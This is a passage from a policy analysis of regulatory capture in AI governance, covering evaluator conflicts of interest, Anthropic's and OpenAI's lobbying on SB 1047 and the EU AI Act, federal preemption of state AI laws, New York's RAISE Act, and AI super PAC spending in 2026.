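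As critics say, Anthropic pays its evaluator. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly for now but would prefer that governments or a pooled fund pay in the long run. METR, by contrast, was to use its own resources.

Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's products. Under a partnership that Anthropic (2025) announced nine months earlier, the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A damaging report about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales, and that risk may matter more than the fee. Even if Accenture received the whole billion, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue.

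Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can argue that it is too large to depend on one client and is free to evaluate other developers. But the people who run Accenture's Claude business are still likely to care what its evaluators publish. Among Anthropic's evaluators, Accenture has the more conventional conflict of interest, but METR's friendships have received much more attention.

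### Remedies for each kind of tie

A cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for firms they oversaw, is meant to keep officials from being lenient in return for a job. US law already imposes a one-year period on senior bank examiners. The SEC study suggests that a long ban could discourage skilled people from joining a regulator and give those who do join less reason to show how well they can enforce the rules. A ban on joining only the companies an official has evaluated would do less harm than a ban on the whole industry, though in AI even this could rule out many jobs, because a handful of companies account for so many of them. California's AB 1405 is narrower still, since it only forbids auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it.

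When an official's investments create a conflict of interest, the usual remedies are sale and recusal, which means staying out of decisions that affect one's own interests. Ian Hogarth, the investor who became the first chair of the UK institute, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build the most capable models. Recusal works well for an official with shares in one company, but someone with hundreds of AI investments would have to withdraw from most of AI policy.

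Neither remedy does much to reduce cultural capture. Rotating embedded evaluators among companies would limit how close they grow to any one company, but they would lose some of what they have learned about its systems. Teams could also include people from other professions, such as accident investigators or financial auditors, who are less likely to share the developers' assumptions. A second group could repeat a sample of the evaluations without knowing the first group's results.

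The best evidence on paying evaluators comes from a different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how the auditors were paid.

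Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. A central fund would allow this without making them dependent on the company they assess or on donors who may own part of that company. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, but a state could keep the yearly audit and have someone else assign the auditor.

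Evaluators assigned by a public body would also need a legal right of access, because an evaluator that a company can dismiss has a reason to avoid criticizing it. According to Hot Air, Amodei proposed in November 2026 that every frontier developer should have to admit embedded evaluators, who could come from the government or from private organizations that it licenses. Such a law would remove Anthropic's power to dismiss METR. It would also make licences valuable, so the officials who grant them would need the same rules on jobs, investments and recusal as the evaluators.

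## Companies' part in drafting the rules

A company can shape a law without friends in government by openly proposing the wording. The fourth test for capture compares what companies asked for with what lawmakers wrote. Letters and drafts have dates, so this test can come closer than the other three to showing that an industry caused a shift in policy.

### From access to capture

Access, lobbying, influence and capture are easy to confuse. Access is the chance to put a case to an official, for example in a meeting. Lobbying is the attempt to change the official's decision, and influence is the difference the attempt makes. Influence becomes capture when a company deliberately uses it to move a rule away from the public interest.

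Most of the available figures measure access or lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite findings that industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. High-level members of the European Commission held 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry. Officials evidently heard much more from companies than from anyone else, but these figures don't show how often officials did what the companies wanted.

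Even an agency's official reply to a comment is poor evidence that the comment influenced the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a public comment, it made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments, including many they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court.

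News reports have similar limits. Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review that there is no accepted unit for measuring capture, so any count depends on what the researcher treats as a case. The 249 cases that Birhane and colleagues found in 100 articles illustrate the difficulty. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories found by searching for news around the four political events. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had built of articles on regulation and capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from that collection but in only 3 percent of the Reuters stories.

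Two people independently labelled each article using the list of 27 patterns. They chose the same labels for 21 articles, partly agreed on 44, and had no label in common on 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is normal in such work, but so much initial disagreement suggests that the categories leave a lot to the reader's judgment.

Even with better agreement, the count would not have proved capture. Birhane and colleagues say in the paper that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and they offer their results as a source of hypotheses. In a summary for the public, they drop this caution and write of the industry's "control of narrative and regulation".

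### Comparing the drafts

An investigator who has the documents can get closer to influence in five steps:

1. List everything the company asked for, with dates, including requests that would cost it money.
2. Compare successive drafts of the rule and mark each change.
3. Match the changes to the requests, and record the refusals as well as the successes.
4. Find out who else wanted each change, and why.
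5. Judge each change against a stated model of the public interest, such as the five claims set out earlier for a frontier AI law.

The refusals matter because a company that asks for thirty things will probably get a few of them regardless of its influence. The fourth step substitutes for an experiment nobody can run, in which lawmakers write the same bill without hearing from the company. If three groups with opposed interests all wanted a clause removed, its removal is weak evidence of any one group's influence. The last step is necessary because companies sometimes ask for changes that improve the bill.

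California's deadline for reporting safety incidents is an example of a misleading match between a company's request and a law. In a letter of July 2024, Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature to extend the deadline in SB 1047 from 72 hours to 15 days, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people handling the incident. The legislature did not extend the deadline, and Anthropic (2024) complained about this to Governor Newsom in August. But SB 53, which became law a year later, gives developers 15 days. Anyone who compared only the July letter with SB 53 might conclude that Anthropic wrote the clause.

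The EU's AI Act, published eleven days before Anthropic's letter, already gave providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report most serious incidents. Anthropic and SB 53's drafters could both have taken the 15-day deadline from the Act. SB 53 also differs from Anthropic's request by requiring developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic may still have influenced the clause, since it could have asked again in 2025. The matching deadline isn't enough to show whether it did, but correspondence about SB 53 could provide the evidence.

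### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

SB 1047 is an unusually good case for this procedure because Anthropic listed its requests in one letter and reported on the results in another. Earlier drafts would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have reviewed yearly certifications from developers. A California State Assembly committee then proposed amendments to let the Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027 and to require outside audits from 2028.

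In its July letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended it in August. The table shows what happened to eight of the requests.

| Anthropic's request | The amended bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the quality of a developer's safety plan count when a court decides whether it took reasonable care | Linked liability to the plan | Met |
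| Remove references to perjury | Removed the perjury penalty | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its powers to another state agency | Partly met |
| Limit lawsuits before any harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Narrowed them, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill | Partly met |
| Replace deletion of a model, as a legal remedy, with secure storage | No longer named deletion as a remedy | Partly met |
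| Drop the duty of cloud companies to identify large customers | Kept it | Refused |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Kept them broad | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Kept 72 hours | Refused |

Most of these results come from Anthropic's own second letter, in which it called the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the removal of the perjury penalty. The bill's supporters described the change concerning deletion in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

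The best evidence that the letter had some influence is Wiener's own statement. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reports him saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and had addressed the main concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". A senator who needs votes has a reason to advertise his concessions, so Wiener may have exaggerated his. But his statement, the timing and the matches together make it hard to believe that companies had no effect.

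Anthropic's share of the effect is harder to determine. The bill's supporters attributed the end of the Frontier Model Division to stakeholders who feared excessive overhead. Startup investors had complained that developers could go to jail under the bill, which may also have prompted the change on perjury. Some critics were outside the industry. On August 7, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) sent Wiener a letter in which the committee's senior Democrat gave her own views on the bill. Twelve days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly. They acknowledged the amendments but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

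The requests fit badly with entry-barrier capture. Anthropic wanted to let a state agency raise the threshold for covered models, which would exempt some developers from the bill. It also wanted a model adapted from someone else's to count as new only if the adaptation cost at least $10 million, which it said would limit the burden to better-resourced companies. If any of this was capture, it was corrosive capture, since most of the requests would have reduced the duties of every covered developer, including Anthropic.

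Whether the public lost depends mainly on the limits on enforcement before harm occurs. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials would probably make some of the wrong ones mandatory. It wanted developers held responsible for actual catastrophes instead, including some that another company or a criminal had helped cause. A fair list of its requests has to include this one, which would have cost developers money.

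Here too, however, liability is a weak deterrent against disasters that cost more than the developer can pay. If a developer worth $20 billion caused $100 billion in damage, a lawsuit could recover at most a fifth of the loss. Under the public-interest model set out earlier, the change therefore gave up some protection against the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. How much it gave up depends on whether the Frontier Model Division would have known which precautions to demand, which Anthropic reasonably doubted.

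Another of Anthropic's reasons, which was easier to check, was that the duty of cloud companies to identify large customers duplicated "existing federal requirements". The Commerce Department had proposed a similar rule for foreign customers in January 2024 but had not adopted it, so the reason was weaker than Anthropic made it sound. The legislature kept the duty. One overstatement doesn't prove an intent to harm the public, but a pattern of them would be better evidence of intent than any match in wording.

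### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not cover general-purpose AI. Lawmakers later discussed treating such systems as "high risk", which would have imposed strict requirements for transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper opposing this classification. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper and records of OpenAI's meetings for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

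OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made generative AI high risk if its output could pass for a person's work, and to rely on labelling instead. It asked for exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person would check. It also asked to be allowed to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

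The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 matched several of these requests. It did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high risk, left out the amendment on generative AI, and exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for."

That is true of several clauses, but Perrigo's article could lead readers to overestimate what OpenAI achieved. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to keep the strictest duties off general-purpose systems, so the matches are better evidence of the industry's influence than of OpenAI's. The Parliament also added duties for "foundation models", the powerful systems on which other products depend. Developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported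 the new category, but the September paper argued for fewer duties, and ChatGPT's success had since changed the debate.

Companies kept trying to weaken the Parliament's text before the final law passed. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct. The 2024 law kept binding duties, with extra ones for the most capable models, and denied those models the open-source exemption.

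OpenAI's requests vary widely in how well they serve the public interest. A person who checks every exam question can catch most mistakes, so exempting such uses probably did the public little harm. Microsoft and Google argued that strict duties should fall on the companies that apply AI rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. This is more worrying because it resembles the arrangement in the mathematical model described earlier, in which rules aimed mainly at the specialist can reduce total spending on safety. The final law put duties on both kinds of company, so this lobbying only partly succeeded.

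### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act leaves many details of its rules on general-purpose models to a Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the Code between late 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. They published three drafts before the final version, so researchers can compare the versions.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained in April 2025 that developers had private workshops with the drafters while civil society groups had far less opportunity to take part. Birhane and colleagues go further than this complaint about access, stating in one clause of their paper that the Code "was diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". Their source is an article in which Laura Cabrera and two co-authors urged the drafters to change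 course before the Code was final.

The third draft moved discrimination from the risks that every developer of a top-tier model had to assess to a list of further risks to consider. This matched companies' wish for a shorter compulsory list. But the law could also justify the change, because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most powerful models, and even a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants. Critics could reply that the same definition mentions fundamental rights by name. When the law supports two readings and companies lobby for one of them, the drafters' choice of that reading is weak evidence that the lobbying decided the matter.

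Under the final Code, signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This protection is weaker than in the early drafts because each company judges for itself whether discrimination by its model is serious enough to count. To show capture, critics would need the companies' comments on each draft and some sign that the drafters had preferred the longer list in the early drafts until companies objected.

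### Influence before the first draft

Comparing drafts can't reveal influence on the first one. An interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study thought the period before a proposal exists may be the most important, because it fixes what the law will look like.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider, as an important channel of influence. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in 9.

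These numbers show what experts considered important, not how often each method changed a rule. The interviewer gave the experts a list of methods, which may have prompted some answers. The sample was small and not random, and only two interviews were with current or former congressional staff. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had.

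SB 1047's central duty required each developer to write a safety plan. Anthropic noted in its July letter that such plans resembled the policies that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, so the bill used an idea from the industry before Anthropic requested any changes. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that large companies want laws that copy their existing practices, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Another, innocent explanation is that a legislator who needs a workable safety plan will start with one that somebody has tried.

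SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing center. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of academics to study the regulation of frontier AI. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener then amended his bill to require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

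In several ways SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024 than the amended SB 1047 was. Developers decide what goes into their frameworks, there is no new regulator, and the reporting deadline is 15 days. But SB 53 lacks the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. If Anthropic had dictated the bill, we would expect it to include that liability, unless Anthropic's request had been insincere.

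The experts' report is another possible explanation for the similarities. So is Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which gave Wiener good reason to make SB 53 a lighter bill that Newsom would sign. Neither explanation makes SB 53 independent of industry. Fei-Fei Li, one of the report's three lead authors, had co-founded an AI startup and publicly opposed SB 1047. If companies helped bring about the veto, they also influenced SB 53, even if they never requested specific wording.

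The history of California's two auditing laws is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both SB 813 and AB 1405, but their support doesn't show whether they changed the bills. There is some earlier evidence for SB 813. Anthropic's August 2024 letter mentioned "a system of private regulators" as one way to make safety plans effective. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had developed that idea in a paper, and SB 813's independent verifiers are a milder version of it.

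The idea may have come partly from the industry, but at least one important change went against the industry. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers that passed certification some protection from lawsuits, but under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. For AB 1405, an investigator would look first at what developers and auditing firms asked for in the clauses on registration and independence, because those clauses decide who may sell audits.

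### Why regulators need biased information

Lawmakers can't avoid these problems by refusing to listen to companies. Dickinson observes that policymakers who recognize how little they know turn to those who know more, and in AI these are often dominant companies with something to gain. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that experts from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited their employer.

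Anthropic's letters also mix useful information with arguments that favor companies. Anthropic reported that applying its own safety policy to a first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities, although its leaders had spent months drafting the policy. Few people outside the company could have known this, and it was useful to anyone writing a similar rule, but it also supported leaving the details to the companies.

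*Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai 2016) presents a mathematical model in which an industry can spend resources to shift a regulator's preferences toward its own. Only some of the industry's actions also produce information that reduces uncertainty about policy, but the chance to shift the regulator gives the industry a reason to produce more of it. A regulator that nobody could sway might therefore learn less and make worse rules.

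A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the public's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and what the public wants, plus the remaining uncertainty about the rule's effects. That uncertainty is 9 without the industry's information and 4 with it, and providing the information moves an open-minded regulator 2 units toward the industry.

| Regulator | Distance from what the public wants | Uncertainty | Public's loss |
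|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, can't be swayed | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Neutral, open to the industry's information | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Starts 2 units stricter than the public wants, open to the information | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The public does better with a regulator the industry can sway than with one who learns nothing, and does best with one who starts as a skeptic. Tai reaches the same conclusion in general terms, arguing that a legislature should want a regulator who starts out more opposed to the industry than the legislature is, and who responds to useful information but not to other pressure. But if the information moved the neutral regulator 3 units instead of 2, the loss would be 13, and the public would do better if the regulator didn't listen.

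Companies can also gain control by providing too much information. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, called this "information capture" in a 2010 article. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a company can submit as much technical material as it likes. Suppose the file on a rule grows to 20,000 pages. A consumer group with one analyst who reads 40 pages an hour would need 500 hours to read it, or more than twelve working weeks. A company with ten analysts could do it in a little over one week. If the consumer group gives up, the agency hears mostly from companies, even though the process was open to everyone and nobody lied. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this result counts as capture only if the company also intended it, and a long comment may simply reflect a complicated subject.

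Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in public comments on AI. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and used software to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone.

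This is somewhat reassuring, but citations are an imperfect measure of what Wagner described. A company can overwhelm a reader with technical detail from its own work without citing anything, and its most valuable information is often unpublished. The study also left out attachments to the comments and could not cover private meetings. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited more laws and government documents than businesses did, so some companies may leave the formal argument to their associations.

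Commenters who mostly cite themselves may be a better warning sign. Tran and colleagues examined 779 commenters for self-citation and found that 38 of them produced 55 percent of all references to a commenter's own work. Of the 38, ten were businesses, 13 were civil society organizations, and the rest were universities and trade associations. An official who wants independent evidence therefore has to check who produced it, whatever kind of organization sent the comment.

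The study does not measure whether any comment changed a policy, partly because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. When one does, researchers could apply the drafting test to the whole set of comments. If agencies adopted requests from companies more often than similar, equally well-supported requests from universities or advocacy groups, that would be much better evidence of unequal influence than the number of comments or citations.

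## Capture that weakens or blocks rules

Companies that dislike a rule can try to soften its wording, have it delayed, overridden or repealed, or keep a legislature from passing it. Carpenter and Moss speak of corrosive capture when organized firms make regulation less robust than the legislature intended or than would be in the public interest. By "less robust" they mean less strict or less costly for the firms in its wording, application or enforcement. In entry-barrier capture, by contrast, the firms want the rule and use it against their competitors.

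Huntington, Bernstein and Stigler mostly had entry barriers in mind. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the volume's last chapter, Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably now considerably more common. One reason is that agencies governing a single industry, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did, have become rarer, while rules on health, safety and the environment have spread. Companies usually have more to resist in these rules than to gain from them.

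The other reason is that firms agree more readily on cutting costs they all bear than on barriers that would shut some of them out. If ten firms each spend $5 million a year complying with a rule, all ten gain from its repeal. But if only three of them can easily get a licence, the other seven will oppose it. Carpenter and Moss make this point about cultural capture, where companies have to agree on a message before they can spread it, but the point applies to lobbying too.

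The judge Richard Posner, who wrote a chapter for the volume, sees the same trend. He concludes that the word "capture" has lost its meaning because firms now mostly try to weaken regulation rather than control it. Moss and Carpenter prefer to keep the word and define it more broadly.

Carpenter and Moss take their example of corrosion by preemption from mortgage lending. In the 1990s and early 2000s two federal bank regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federal savings institutions and national banks, though the laws themselves remained in place. Banks could also choose the legal form that put them under the least rigorous regulator. Carpenter and Moss offer this as a plausible case, not a proved one. How much borrowers lost depends on the strictness of the federal rules that applied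 instead.

### When there is no rule to examine

A country may have no AI safety law because it doesn't need one, because lawmakers considered one and decided against it, or because companies stopped it. The absence of a law is therefore not evidence for or against capture. Weak or missing rules were the outcome that most worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

Blocking a law is easier than passing one. Suppose a bill has to clear four stages, such as a committee, both chambers and the president, with a 70 percent chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is about 24 percent. If supporters guarantee that it passes one stage, that chance rises to 34 percent, but if opponents guarantee that it fails one, the chance falls to zero. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* makes this point about campaign money, which can help stop or weaken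 a bill even when it can't get one passed.

An investigator looking for a blocked rule has to examine bills that died in committee and requests for rules that an agency turned down, because there are no successive drafts to compare. Under one proposal in the Carpenter and Moss volume, the White House office that reviews agencies' planned rules would also review their failures to act. This would create better records, since an agency would have to give reasons for doing nothing, and others could check those reasons.

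### The attempts to override state AI laws

The obstacles to new federal rules for companies also make it harder for Congress to override state laws. Senators rejected a broad proposal to preempt state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Later in 2025, supporters tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill while the White House prepared an executive order. Senator Brian Schatz promised that Democrats would block the defense bill if it included preemption, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*. President Trump signed the order on December 11.

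The table lists the order and the main proposals that followed. Most entries draw on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The entry on the House draft draws on Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and the details of the November revision come from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

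| Measure | Effect on state laws | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | A Justice Department task force challenges them in court; states with "onerous" AI laws lose some broadband funding | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Congress would override laws that the White House considers too burdensome | A "minimally burdensome" national standard |
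| House discussion draft, June 2026 | States could not regulate how companies build AI for three years, but could regulate its use | Published safety frameworks, audits every six months, penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement, July 2026 | Laws like Colorado's would give way where they conflict with federal regulation | None |
| FRONTIER Act | No new state duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Includes safety incident reporting |
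| Planned revision of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only less protective state laws would give way ("floor preemption") | Wider incident reporting; disclosure and audits when AI helps to build AI |

None of these measures had become a statute by the end of November 2026, so most can't yet meet the requirement of a shift in policy. Colorado comes closest to meeting it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a lighter one based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

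In Colorado, a company openly challenged a law and the law was then weakened, but the company may not have caused the change. Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the original act when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it once. A lawsuit is also an unusual means of capture, because a judge decides whether the law is valid. If Colorado weakened the law because it expected to lose in court, the law itself may have been flawed.

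Whether preemption harms the public depends on what replaces the state laws. The June draft would have required audits of the largest developers twice as often as Illinois does, so it might have protected the public better, at least until the duties and the freeze both expired after three years. The executive order offers no replacement. If it removed state rules for developers, the remaining duties would fall on the businesses that adapt and use their models. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* presents a mathematical model in which weak rules aimed only at such businesses can make AI less safe than no rules would.

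There is good evidence that companies wanted preemption and worked for it. Policy analysts said in May 2026 that major technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for a federal standard that would override state laws. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a political group that AI investors and executives fund, urged Congress to adopt the White House framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. The evidence does not include proof of influence, such as correspondence showing that officials took the terms of the order or the framework from companies, or would have chosen different terms without the companies' involvement.

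### Why officials might want preemption anyway

Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), a report on the framework, quotes David Sacks as saying that 50 different state regimes "threaten to stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". Sacks's technology investments give him a possible interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable. If complying with each state's rules took $50,000 of legal work, a company active in all 50 states would spend $2.5 million. A large developer could easily absorb that, but a startup might not survive it. On this argument, the state laws are the barrier to entry, and preemption would remove it.

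The argument is stronger for some laws than for others. States have passed quite different rules on discrimination, deepfakes and workplace surveillance, and a business that uses AI across the country may have to follow them all. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois cover the same few developers and share much of their content. Where they differ, a developer can often satisfy all three by following the strictest. For example, an incident report that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's usual 15-day deadline.

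Someone who objects only to the patchwork of state rules should accept a strict national standard. The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome" one, so the burden is at least part of its objection. The reaction to floor preemption is a less useful test of motives. Floor preemption would let states add stricter rules, so even a sincere supporter of uniformity has a reason to oppose it.

The fear of losing to China may be equally sincere. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. He says many policymakers around the world have held this belief since 2022, but he thinks it is dangerously wrong and that national security calls for stronger rules. If he is right, those policymakers made a mistake, which counts as capture only if companies deliberately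 caused it at the public's expense.

The Trump administration changed its position as AI systems became more capable, which is some evidence that its earlier view was sincere. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the federal AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". Less than a year later, the administration assigned the same office to review models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials who were only doing what companies wanted would have had less reason to change course, although the reviews are voluntary and place little burden on companies.

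Voters may also have chosen the policy. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump won. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation less likely to be capture when it comes through elections than when a regulator starts it. But voters also elected the state legislators who passed AI laws. Texas's law, which had support from both parties, could lose some of its provisions under the White House framework.

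The November 2026 midterms are no clearer as a verdict. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to other causes, including the cost of living, the war in Iran and the losses a president's party usually suffers at midterms. The Senate's 99–1 vote is better evidence about preemption because senators were voting on that question, and the result makes it hard to argue that voters' representatives wanted state laws overridden.

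### The rewriting of New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act shows a clearer shift in policy because the legislature had already passed a stricter version. That version forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Hochul agreed to sign has no such ban, and its maximum penalty for a first violation is a tenth of the original. The public lost some protection if courts could have determined which risks were unreasonable, but otherwise lost little.

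The change in the text is on record, and Andrews reported pressure from the technology industry before the change. The inference that the pressure caused the change is fairly strong. But California's SB 53, which had become law less than three months earlier, also lacks the ban and sets the maximum at $1 million. Hochul presented her version as a common benchmark with California's. She signed it eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, when a law that matched California's was easier to defend against complaints about a patchwork of state laws.

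Not everything in the new text can be explained by copying California. New York also charges large developers for the office that oversees them, which an industry that controlled the wording would be unlikely to have asked for. An investigator would need the companies' dated requests to the governor's office and any earlier draft of her terms to determine how much influence they had. If she had planned to follow California before the companies complained, their pressure explains much less of the text.

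### Campaign money and the author of the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 and became the main target of AI campaign money. Most of that money came through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The AI industry, at least, has not united behind lower regulatory costs. Leading the Future, which favors light federal regulation, raised more than $125 million in 2025. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among its donors. Its rival, Public First, favors stricter rules and received $1 million from Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by an associated group, Public First Action, according to Scripps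 News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred its gifts from being spent on elections, though the gifts may free other donors' money for campaigns.

According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Sledge's count from Federal Election Commission records puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of what the two networks spent on all the year's primaries. Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much AI money on his side.

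One candidate's defeat could contribute to capture by frightening other politicians, even though it does not itself change a rule. Carpenter and Moss list threats of political retaliation among the ways an industry can deter an official who would otherwise serve the public. Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily to punish opponents in 2024. If the threat worked, we would expect other politicians to have backed away from AI rules after June.

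Politicians in the public eye mostly were not deterred. Illinois's governor signed the strictest of the three state acts within weeks of the primary, and Representative Lori Trahan spent November strengthening the FRONTIER Act. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million in support of Byron Donalds, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman also dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to the group. These cases are evidence against a strong deterrent effect, but they would not include a legislator who quietly decided not to introduce a bill.

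Election results are weak evidence of either group's influence on policy. When NDTV Profit published its figures, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two races still uncalled, compared with ten of the 17 backed by Public First. But Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway.

The dates of a donation and a bill can also mislead. Leading the Future supported Representative Jay Obernolte in his primary on June 2, and two days later he and Trahan released the draft that would freeze state laws. The draft was 269 pages long, so work on it surely began long before the primary. The group had praised him as one of its "proven legislative champions", which suggests it was rewarding views he already held. The draft also contained audits and daily fines for the largest developers. The same caution applies to Public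 First's support for Representative Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI. An investigator would compare each member's positions before and after the money arrived.

### Europe's delay of the high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

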